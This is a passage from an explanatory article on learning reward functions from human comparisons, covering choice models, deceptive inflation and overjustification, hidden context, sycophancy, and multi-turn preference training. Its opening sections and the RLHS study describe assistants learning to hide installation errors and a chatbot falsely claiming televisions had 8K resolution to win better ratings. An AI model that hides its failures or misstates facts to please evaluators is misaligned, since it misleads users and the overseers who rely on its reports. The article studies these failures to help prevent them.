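| Tries, with errors suppressed | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.4 |

The trained assistant suppresses errors. It would leave them visible only if the evaluator suspected that there was a hidden failure behind more than 71% of empty logs, because an empty log would then look worse to her than an error message. The paper tested its own version with a program as the evaluator, and the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

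*When Your AIs Deceive You* defines *deceptive inflation* as occurring when a policy looks better than the truly best one and the evaluator overestimates its return by more, on average, than the best policy's. The paper also defines *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up true return so that the evaluator underestimates its return less. For example, a PhD student might spend a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving the supervisor well informed but with no time to plan what to do next.

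In the paper's example of overjustification, a successful installation normally leaves no message. The assistant can switch on a long log that proves the success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6 points, or 4 with the long log. A failure is always visible and loses 2 points. When there is no message, a sceptical evaluator believes there is a 10% chance that the installation succeeded, and a trusting one believes there is a 90% chance.

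| What the assistant does | True average return | As the sceptic sees it | As the trusting evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, with the normal log | 2 | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| Tries, with the long log | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The sceptical evaluator gets an assistant that produces long logs, and the trusting evaluator gets one that installs nothing. No level of trust makes the best option look best, because attempting the installation sometimes produces an error, while skipping it always leaves a silent log.

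The paper proves that every harmful mistake of this kind involves one of these two failures, as long as the state fully determines what the evaluator sees. A policy's apparent return is its true return plus the evaluator's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. Suppose training picks a policy that looks better than the best policy but has a lower true return. Apparent return minus true return must then be larger for the chosen policy than for the best one. So either she overestimates the chosen policy more, which is deceptive inflation, or she underestimates it less, which is overjustification.

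### When no correction is possible from the answers

A learner could try to correct for an evaluator's limited view by including the evaluator's beliefs in the choice model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* tested this in four settings with a synthetic evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. The standard learner found the best policy in none of the settings, and the corrected learner found it in three. The paper attributes one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's answers didn't contain enough information to guarantee it.

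In the example with suppressed errors, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to suppress errors. From the evaluator's answers, a learner can therefore infer only the average of the rewards for these two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks they are equally likely, a reward of 6 for both fits her answers as well as 0 for a success without suppression and 12 for a success with it. Under the second pair of rewards, suppressing errors has an average return of 2.5 and leaving them visible has an average return of −2.5. Even a learner that knows exactly what she sees and believes could still train an assistant to hide its failures, however many comparisons it collects.

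In general, a change G′ to the returns is invisible if it leaves every believed return the same:

$$\sum_\sigma B(\sigma \mid o)\, G'(\sigma) = 0 \quad \text{for every } o$$

If no reward function can produce a nonzero change of this kind, the answers determine the returns up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns. This condition holds in the paper's example with the long log, where the corrected learner found the best policy with both a sceptical and a trusting evaluator.

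Outside such small examples, the learner wouldn't know people's beliefs, which differ from person to person. Also, nobody forms beliefs about the complete state of a computer. The paper suggests modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them.

### Feedback before and after the outcome

An assistant can also influence what the evaluator expects to happen next. If it wrongly tells a shopper that a television has every feature she wants, she will be pleased with the conversation until the television arrives. Her mistaken expectation comes from the behaviour she is judging, so training on her judgements can make the mistake larger.

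Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared feedback given before and after the outcome. They trained chatbots to advise customers choosing between three products. Only the chatbot knew each product's features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose between two chatbot services, either straight after the conversation and purchase or after a simulation had revealed whether the product met its needs. Each version was trained on 10,000 comparisons.

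They measured the benefit to the customer separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

When Llama-2-7B learned from immediate feedback through a reward model, simulated customers gave it an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average benefit was −0.71. With feedback given after the outcome, the average rating fell to 0.41 and the average benefit rose to 0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the other chatbot correctly reported that none did.

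Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited online, 100 for each version. Each person's task was to buy a product with a certain feature. They asked the chatbot about it, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

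| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Purchases returned | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so they did not show that one chatbot was much worse for its customers. The result is good evidence that people's judgements change when they see consequences. It is weaker evidence about training on human hindsight, because a language model provided the training feedback. The task was also unusually simple, since one fact determined whether a purchase was good.

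Simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate to help. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself instead of relying on the larger model, the average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by praising a product.

They also calculate how much the evaluator can still miss. Suppose she sees N further steps, the discount factor is γ, and the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R. The steps she doesn't see can change the difference between two returns by at most

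$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and R equal to 1, this limit is 9 points with no further steps, 1.1 with 20 and 0.05 with 50. The false claim, as in the example of the car about to crash, is that the sum inside the segment determines the choice. Hindsight makes this claim nearly true by extending the segment to include almost everything she cares about.

### Many evaluators, one score

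Reward learning usually pools answers from many people, and the learner's data doesn't include who gave which answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects an answer but is missing from that data *hidden context*. It can be the evaluator's identity, the day of the week or the instructions she received.

Write *z* for the hidden context and u(i, z) for the benefit of option *i* in that context. If everyone chooses without mistakes and there are no ties, the pooled choice probability is

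$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_z \Pr(z)\,\mathbf{1}\left[u(i,z) > u(j,z)\right]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The size of each person's preference has disappeared from the formula.

Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit and 49% prefer B to A by 10. B is better on average by 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1, or 4.39 units. But A wins 51% of the comparisons, so A's fitted score is log(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, higher than B's, and a policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses A.

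No method could recover the average benefit from these answers, because the answers would be the same if the 49% preferred B by only half a unit, in which case A would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic algorithm can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context.

Logistic noise in each person's answers would help here. People who prefer A by 1 unit would choose it only 73% of the time, while the others would almost always choose B, so A would win 37% of the comparisons. But the logistic curve flattens for strong preferences. If 80% preferred A by 5 units and 20% preferred B by 100, A would win 79% of the comparisons even though B is better by 16 units on average.

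Hidden context violates the assumption that a choice depends only on the two options' scores, because the choice also depends on who is making it. Even if each individual's choices follow a logistic curve, the pooled choices may not, because an average of different logistic curves generally isn't logistic.

### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another option. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate gets points for every rival a voter ranks lower. The theorem assumes that evaluators see every pair equally often and that the learner can give each option its own score.

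The result holds because the slope of the loss with respect to each option's score is zero at the minimum. With the logistic curve, this happens only when the option's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the fitted scores rank the options by observed win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a minimum exists. This penalty does not change the ranking.

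With three options, this ranking can differ from both the average benefit and the majority's choices:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 51% of people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit to the other 49% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average benefit | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average win rate | 51% | 74.5% | 24.5% |
| Fitted score, with X set to 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.80 |

X has the highest average benefit, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. The fitted model still ranks Y first, because everyone prefers Y to Z. It predicts that people choose Y over X 67% of the time, when the true figure is 49%. If Z weren't in the data, X would rank first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head.

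The rule also rewards dishonest answers. If the 51% who like X best pretended to prefer Z to Y, the average win rates would be 51% for X, 50% for Z and 49% for Y, so X would come first.

The Borda count can be a reasonable summary. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks options by average benefit when the hidden context adds an independent random amount to each option's benefit, drawn from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. It also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which could help protect against a dangerous minority but can harm minorities with a great deal at stake. In the paper's example, most users of a college adviser chatbot come from wealthy families and don't want to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The learned reward discourages the chatbot from mentioning the grants, which slightly helps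 most users and badly hurts those who need the money.

They also tested hidden context in an Anthropic dataset where half the comparisons favoured the more helpful chatbot response and half the more harmless one. They fitted one scoring model to each half and one to the whole dataset, then gave the models pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

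| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's training data did not show which instruction lay behind each answer, so the model had to merge two aims into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues then fitted a distribution of scores to each response. When the halves were combined, the distributions were wider relative to the differences between responses, which is a sign of hidden context. Judging each response by the low end of its distribution reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4% with one version of the method and 20.3% with another, but agreement on helpfulness fell to about 66%.

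Collecting more pairwise comparisons may not reveal what types of evaluator made them. Suppose half the evaluators rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them in reverse. They then split evenly on every pair. The same happens if half rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y, although the two populations are divided in different ways. Raheja and Pochhi report that rankings of at least three responses are necessary to identify hidden types of evaluator.

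### The other option on show

A single evaluator may also judge an option differently depending on what she compares it with. The general formula for such choices replaces the difference between two scores with a function *g* of the pair:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(i,j)}}, \qquad g(j,i) = -g(i,j)$$

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which g(i, j) is the difference between the two scores.

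Suppose an evaluator prefers the more accurate of two responses if the difference in accuracy is large, and the friendlier one if it is small. She compares these three responses:

| | Accuracy | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 3 | 1 |
| **Y** | 2 | 2 |
| **Z** | 1 | 3 |

To one judge, a 1-point difference in accuracy seems small and a 2-point difference seems large. She prefers Y to X and Z to Y because they are friendlier, but X to Z because X is more accurate. Single scores can't reproduce this cycle, since Y would have to score higher than X, Z higher than Y, and X higher than Z.

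The assumption that each option has a single score fails here. Replacing the logistic curve with another rising curve wouldn't help, and neither would replacing partial return with regret or bootstrapped return, since both also give each segment one score.

If she sees all three pairs equally often, the fit gives the responses equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. Training a policy on these scores does not favour any of the three. If the dataset leaves out the comparison of X with Z, the fit ranks Z first, although Z is the least accurate. If it leaves out X with Y instead, the fit ranks X first.

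### Four responses to a mistaken user

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) construct a case with four responses to a user who holds a false belief. Responses *a* and *b* agree with the user, while *c* and *d* correct the mistake. A language model produces them with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and evaluators compare pairs drawn at those rates. The evaluators' choice probabilities are invented for the proof, not taken from human data. The scores that best fit these choice probabilities are −0.274 for *a*, 0.024 for *b*, 0.145 for *c* and −0.281 for *d*.

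| Pair | Share of comparisons | Evaluators prefer the first response | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 16% | 49.1% | 43% |
| *a* and *c* | 9% | 41.4% | 40% |
| *a* and *d* | 3% | 12.6% | 50% |
| *b* and *c* | 47% | 35.6% | 47% |
| *b* and *d* | 16% | 98.0% | 58% |
| *c* and *d* | 9% | 5.6% | 60% |

Most evaluators prefer *c* to *b*, *b* to *d*, and *d* to *c*, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The fit gives *c* the highest score, although evaluators prefer *d* to *c* 94% of the time.

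The proof concerns the comparison between agreeing and correcting. Shapira and colleagues measure the evaluators' bias by averaging the log-odds over all pairs with one response of each kind, which gives 0.316 in favour of agreeing. But the average fitted score of the agreeing responses is about 0.07 lower than that of the correcting ones, so light training on the learned reward would make the model agree less often. With the same numbers, the reversal is harmful if *a* and *b* are the corrections instead, because the evaluators' average log-odds then favour correcting the user while the learned reward favours agreeing.

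This reversal depends partly on how one measures the evaluators' preference. Log-odds give great weight to *b* and *d*, where the evaluators are almost unanimous. By a simple count, the evaluators choose the agreeing response in only 48% of the mixed pairs, which is consistent with the fit. The reversed prediction for *c* and *d* doesn't depend on the measure.

If evaluators saw all six pairs equally often, the average win rates would be 61.5% for *b*, 61.3% for *d*, 43% for *c* and 34% for *a*. The highest score would then go to *b*, which agrees with the user, instead of *c*, which doesn't.

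Shapira and colleagues prove that the learned reward follows the evaluators' average log-odds if the bias is large enough compared with the fit's prediction errors. For these four responses, their condition would require a bias of nearly 9, but the actual bias is 0.316. The guarantee is therefore weak when evaluators are almost unanimous about some pairs.

Raheja and Pochhi state that people's preferences form circles when different attributes dominate different comparisons, but they give no measurements of how often real evaluators choose this way. A related finding from consumer research is the decoy effect, in which adding a third product that is clearly worse than one of two others can make people more likely to choose the product that beats it. Under Luce's axiom, an added option can't raise the share of any existing one. The effect shows that the options on offer can affect people's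 choices, but it involves three products, while evaluators in reward learning usually compare two responses.

Pooled comparisons can form a circle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y, then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Testing whether individuals also have circular preferences requires having the same person judge all three pairs, preferably more than once, and recording who gave each answer.

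## What the assumption means for language models

Circular preferences contradict the claim that each response has a single score. The separate claim that this score contains only the reward inside a segment is often harmless for chatbots, because an evaluator normally compares two complete responses to one prompt. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the segment is one step long. Raheja and Pochhi write r(x, y) for the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, and the usual Bradley-Terry formula applies to the two scores.

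### When the response ends the episode

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article and leaves once she has it. The best possible summary is worth 5 points, and an evaluator compares a summary worth 4 with one worth 2.

| | First summary | Second summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Change in expected return | −1 | −3 | 2 |

All three scores predict that she prefers the first summary 88% of the time, because both summaries answer the same prompt and nothing follows them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes more generally that most language model training concerns single-step decisions, which effectively removes the differences between these choice models.

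An added constant does no harm here either, because every episode lasts one step.

### When the conversation continues

Suppose a user asks when the Giants last won the championship, without saying whether she means the baseball team or the American football team. A correct final answer is worth 4 points and a wrong one is worth 0. Asking a clarifying question subtracts 1 point because she has to answer it. If the assistant guesses the team, it is right half the time, so a guess scores 2 points on average. If it asks first, it scores 4 points minus 1, or 3.

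An evaluator who doesn't know which team the user meant compares the question with the guess. If she judges by partial return, the question scores −1 and the guess scores 2, so she prefers the question 5% of the time. If she judges by regret, the question scores 0 and the guess −1, so she prefers the question 73% of the time. She also prefers it 73% of the time if she judges by bootstrapped return and expects a correct answer to follow the question.

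*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a seller whose opening price seems too high. The offer looks bad on its own, but it may be part of a good strategy for getting a higher final price.

### The missing discount factor

Standard fine-tuning treats each turn of a conversation as a separate problem. It trains the model to give the highest-scoring response at that turn and ignores the scores of later responses. Knox and colleagues point out that this sets the discount factor to zero. They cite ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow, which hold conversations over many turns but were trained this way.

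Knox and colleagues call setting the discount factor to zero an unexplained decision, because rewards in a task with several steps are supposed to be added together. The comparisons can't justify the choice either, since one-step segments give the same learned reward whatever the discount factor.

If evaluators judge by partial return, the zero makes guessing score higher than asking, so the trained assistant guesses. Under the true rewards, asking is better whenever the discount factor is above 0.75.

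If evaluators judge by regret, the same procedure gives the right behaviour. The fitted function is then the optimal advantage, which already accounts for later turns, so the assistant should pick the response with the highest score. That response is the question, which scores 0, while the guess scores −1. The discount factor makes no difference. Knox and colleagues stress that only the interpretation of the learned function changes, not the code.

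In practice, fine-tuning doesn't make the model pick the highest-scoring response every time. It also penalises the model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the version that existed before this stage of training. Raheja and Pochhi give the resulting best policy, in which β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

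Suppose the reference model asks the clarifying question 5% of the time and guesses otherwise. If asking scores 1 point higher than guessing, the trained model asks 13% of the time when β is 1 and 99.9% when β is 0.1. The argument therefore applies most directly when the penalty is weak.

### Why the zero may be protective

The regret model seems to require an evaluator who knows the best possible response. With a shared prompt, she doesn't need to, because the value of the prompt cancels. She only has to judge how well the conversation will go after each response. A reward network could therefore fit her answers with either set of scores below:

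| Stage | Response | Optimal advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Asks which team | 0 | 3 |
| First prompt | Guesses | −1 | 2 |
| After the user names the team | Answers correctly | 0 | 4 |
| After the user names the team | Asks again | −1 | 3 |

With a discount factor of zero, both sets make the assistant ask once and then answer. With a higher discount factor, they can lead to different behaviour. An assistant that adds up bootstrapped returns can earn 3 points for asking again and still earn 4 for answering afterwards. If the discount factor is above 0.25, asking again is worth more than answering at once, so the assistant keeps asking. It fails in the same way as the agent that stopped one step short of its goal.

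A developer who raised the discount factor to make a chatbot plan ahead could therefore make it worse, unless she also changed the choice model. Knox and colleagues see value in a reward function that works over several turns, because it might still be valid if users began to behave differently, and a language model could use it to learn from long-term outcomes. They suggest fitting the regret model, but this requires repeatedly calculating optimal advantages, which is hard to do for a large language model.

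### Whether evaluators look ahead

The advantage interpretation depends on people anticipating later turns. The delivery experiment supports this assumption for a van on a small map, but how a conversation unfolds also depends on what another person will say.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people do anticipate, so that someone who reads half of a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with other approaches the writer could have taken. They cite psychological research on how people imagine future events and alternatives to past ones. That research makes the idea plausible but doesn't show what people do when they compare chatbot responses.

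Lang and colleagues take the opposite view about clarifying questions. They argue that an evaluator can hardly tell whether a question is better than a direct answer without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does with the reply. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that chatbots so rarely ask because evaluators who see a single turn prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question that leaves the request unanswered. The shoppers who lowered their ratings after learning what they had bought had also failed to foresee an outcome.

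If Zhang and colleagues are right, the defence of the zero discount factor fails where looking ahead matters most. They tested whether considering later turns helps in training, but they didn't test human evaluators. They trained models to ask clarifying questions about short factual queries, many of them ambiguous. The training method required ranking several candidate questions for each query. One version ranked them with an existing reward model trained on comparisons of single responses. Another simulated users who meant different things by the query, had the system answer after each user replied, and ranked the questions by how often the answers were right.

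The table gives F1 scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how well the system's answers match the ones the users wanted:

| How the candidate questions were ranked | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, before training on comparisons | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Reward model for single responses | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Correctness of the next answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last method did best with all three models, but it used the known correct answers, which the reward model didn't have. Some of the improvement may come from that information rather than the extra turn. Another method used the simulated replies but ranked questions by how probable they made the correct answers. With Llama 2 it scored 27.2, slightly below the reward model for single responses.

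Lang and colleagues came closer to testing the advantage reading. One small language model played a teacher, another played a student, and a larger model judged the lessons. In one version of the training, the judge compared two responses from the middle of a lesson and was told to consider their effect on the whole conversation. In another, the system continued the lesson from each response, and the judge compared the results. Both versions then trained on each turn separately.

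The judge's inability to see ahead was probably not the main problem, because the second version did no better than the first. In a final comparison of complete lessons, a judge preferred the second version's lessons only 48.5% of the time. A third version learned a score for complete conversations and trained the teacher to plan over all its turns. The judge preferred this version to each of the others about 60% of the time.

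Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates of how a lesson will go become outdated as the teacher changes during training. Scores based on the best possible continuation wouldn't have this problem, but the experiment could only simulate the teacher's actual continuation. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using estimated future value in practice, but it doesn't refute Knox and colleagues' theorem. The students and judges were also artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how far ahead people look.

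Looking ahead can also mislead an evaluator if she expects too much of the assistant. Suppose the assistant answers correctly only 60% of the time after the user names the team. Asking is then worth 1.4 points on average, less than the 2 points for guessing. An evaluator who assumes the assistant will answer correctly still prefers the question.

### Advantages inside a single response

A chatbot writes a response one *token* at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Knox and colleagues distinguish these choices from the turns of a conversation, because the user doesn't intervene between tokens. Choosing tokens one by one is only a way to find a response among an enormous number of possibilities. In the usual method, the model receives a learned reward only at the last token, as a score for the whole response.

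*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward network. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a penalty and solves it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO therefore adjusts the language model until the first term, calculated from the model's probabilities, predicts the evaluators' choices.

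This derivation treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat it for single tokens. The state *s*ₜ is now the prompt with all the tokens so far, and the action *a*ₜ is the next token. For the best policy,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where V* includes the cost of future penalties. The right-hand side is the advantage of the token. With β at 0.1, a token that training has made ten times more probable has an advantage of 0.23, and one that training has made ten times less probable has −0.23.

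Summing over a response cancels all the values in the middle:

$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_0)$$

Two responses to the same prompt have the same start value, so it cancels when they are compared. The end value is zero if nothing follows the response. DPO's score then predicts the same choices as the sum of the token rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward function for tokens in this way. They also show that a language model's logits, the numbers from which it computes token probabilities, can be read as action values, usually written Q.

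Knox and colleagues derive advantages from the assumption that people judge by regret. Rafailov and colleagues also arrive at advantages, but they do so by assuming that people judge by the sum of rewards and then writing that sum in terms of the policy. The token-level result is therefore no evidence that evaluators think about alternatives or later turns.

If the conversation continues, the end value is no longer zero, and DPO's score becomes the change in expected return over the response. DPO then suits evaluators who look ahead. But if they judge by partial return, DPO favours the guess about the Giants, which is the same error that standard fine-tuning with a zero discount factor produces.

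Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level advantages in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained on comparisons of summaries. One summary described an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. They changed the offer to $250,000 for a management job, and the scores for individual tokens identified the two false statements while changing little elsewhere. This suggests that a model trained on comparisons of whole responses can learn which words were wrong. They describe the evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

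The researchers also had the model keep several partial summaries at once and continue the most probable ones. When it kept five, its win rate against the summaries people had preferred rose by 10–15%. When it kept more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The researchers take this as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

### Comparing whole conversations

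Comparisons that cover several turns would make the evaluator's foresight less important, but training pipelines don't yet seem to use them widely, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. One reason, given in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), is that collecting pairwise preferences over long conversations is often impractical.

Researchers have nevertheless built several such methods. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes versions of DPO that compare complete dialogues. *TO-GATE* (2025) applies the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of question sequences that an assistant uses to find out what someone wants. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes DPO on whole trajectories for agents that reason and act over many steps, where the preferred trajectory reaches a correct solution or shows more effective reasoning. It adds that one comparison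 per trajectory gives only coarse guidance about individual steps.

When both conversations start from the same prompt and run to the end, partial return and regret differ only because of luck, which matters here because the user's intentions and replies are uncertain. Suppose the assistant's guess about the Giants is right 70% of the time, so guessing is worth 2.8 points on average and asking is still worth 3. An evaluator who sees complete conversations and judges by partial return prefers asking 27% of the time when the guess was right and 95% of the time when it was wrong, or 47% of the time overall.

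DPO scores only the text the model wrote, and the guess has the same text whether it was right or wrong. DPO therefore scores the guess slightly higher than asking, although asking is better. Lang and colleagues similarly note that a true multi-turn method has to deal with the user's words, which the model doesn't control.

Another method compared complete conversations without giving each one a Bradley-Terry score. The judge preferred its lessons to those from the Bradley-Terry version with full planning 71% of the time for a model with 770 million parameters and 86% for one with 3 billion.

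### Scoring turns and steps by what follows

Another approach keeps single responses as the unit of training but includes later turns in their scores. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, have a language model play the user and continue the conversation after each candidate response. The score for the response is the average result of these continuations:

$$\text{score}(\text{response}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{task success} - \text{length penalty} + \text{rating of the interaction}\,\right]$$

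Another language model supplies the rating. The system then trains on each response separately, effectively with a discount factor of zero, as in standard fine-tuning. The score estimates the action value, as Knox and colleagues' argument requires, without relying on an evaluator to imagine the future.

Wu and colleagues compared the best-trained version of an 8-billion-parameter model with the same model under instructions to ask questions:

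| Task | With instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Editing documents (similarity to the target text, 0 to 100) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code (share passing the tests) | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Solving maths problems (share correct) | 12.5% | 16.5% |

On the document task, scores that included the next one to three turns led to better results than scores for the immediate response alone. The trained model also got much higher ratings for interactivity, but this is weaker evidence because its training reward included similar ratings. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4%.

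*POLO* (2025) compares intermediate results instead. Its agent modifies a molecule over several turns to make it a better drug candidate, and a scoring program rates each version. Training combines the total reward for the sequence with preferences between the molecules in it. These preferences depend on how good a molecule is now, so they could favour a change that doesn't lead to better molecules later. The total reward is meant to discourage this.

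For reasoning problems, some systems label each step with how often a model reaches a correct solution when it continues from that step. Kim and colleagues object that training often treats these labels as immediate rewards, although they depend on what happens later. This matters if the learner adds up the labels. A solution with ten steps labelled 0.8 would get 8 points, while one with three such steps would get 2.4, so training would reward extra steps even if they brought the solution no closer to an answer.

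Kim and colleagues compare partial solutions and score them by a different kind of regret:

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here μ is the policy that actually continues the solution, so a clever first step gets little credit if the model can't finish the argument. Knox and colleagues' regret measure would instead assume a perfect continuation. Using μ suits an evaluator who knows how capable the model is. Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical benchmarks and human preference data.

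### Rewards that need no evaluator

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains on the result of this check. Nobody chooses between two segments, so the method needs no choice model, and the assumption about accumulated reward doesn't apply.

Many recent agents are trained without human comparisons. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs a task several times, compares the final reward of each run with the rest of the group, and gives every response in a run the same credit. As a result, pointless searches in a successful run become more likely along with useful ones. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) checks each turn against four yes-or-no criteria, such as completeness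 and consistency, and uses a weighted sum as the reward for the dialogue. This sum resembles a partial return, but it defines what the designers want the system to do and is not a model of how people judge.

Kim and colleagues credit verifiable rewards with notable progress in mathematical reasoning and code generation, but say these rewards cover only a limited subset of realistic language tasks. Reliable checks are difficult or impossible to write for customer service, teaching and safety-critical decisions, so developers still depend on people's judgements there. AI companies don't seem to have published how much of their training now uses automatic checks and how much uses comparisons.

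## Changing the choice model or changing the question

When no program can check an answer, developers still depend on people's comparisons. To reduce the mismatch between those comparisons and the choice model, they can fit a model that better describes how people judge, or they can prepare and question people in ways that make their answers fit the existing model better.

### Fitting a reward function to regret

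Regret is slow to calculate because state values change whenever the learner adjusts a reward. Knox and colleagues estimate these values from policies prepared in advance, using *successor features*, a technique Barreto and colleagues described in 2016.

The technique requires a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features. On the tiled floor, the features could be clean moves and moves onto the mud, and the weights would be the points for each. The successor features of a policy are the expected amounts of each feature collected by following it from a given state onward. They don't depend on the weights, so the learner calculates them once. Multiplying them by any set of weights and adding the results gives the policy's value under that reward function.

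For a robot on A2, two policies have these successor features:

| Policy | Clean moves | Moves onto the mud | Value if mud loses 5 points | Value if mud earns 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the mud | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Through the mud | 2 | 1 | −7 | −1 |

The learner uses the highest value in the column as its estimate of the state value. If mud loses 5 points, the estimate for A2 is −3. Entering the mud has an action value of −7, so its regret is 4, as in the exact calculation. The full procedure is:

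1. Generate random reward functions and find an optimal policy for each one.
2. Calculate the successor features of these policies for every state and action.
3. For the current weights, estimate state and action values from the best of the prepared policies, and subtract to get the regret of each segment.
4. Put the regrets into the logistic formula and adjust the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss.
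5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the weights that gave the lowest loss.

Step 3 replaces the strict maximum with an average that leans towards the best policies, so that standard software can compute how to adjust the weights.

The estimated values are only as good as the prepared policies. Suppose the learner tries a reward of 3 for entering the mud. A robot could then gain 2 points every two moves indefinitely by stepping on and off the mud. Neither policy in the table does this, so the learner gives A2 a value of 1.

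The 100 artificial tasks on which the regret model did better were random variants of the delivery game. Each segment started on a random tile and contained three random moves, and both learners saw the same pairs of segments. Knox and colleagues compared the two models' average returns at each dataset size, with and without noise. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 86% of these comparisons and at the 1% level in 57%. The experiment measures how useful people's answers would be if they followed each model perfectly.

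For a complex task, someone would have to choose the features and find policies good enough to give accurate values. Knox and colleagues expect progress because early inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also solved the task again at every step, and researchers have since made them much faster. However, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* still uses their original algorithm, again on small grids.

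### Learning a policy without a reward function

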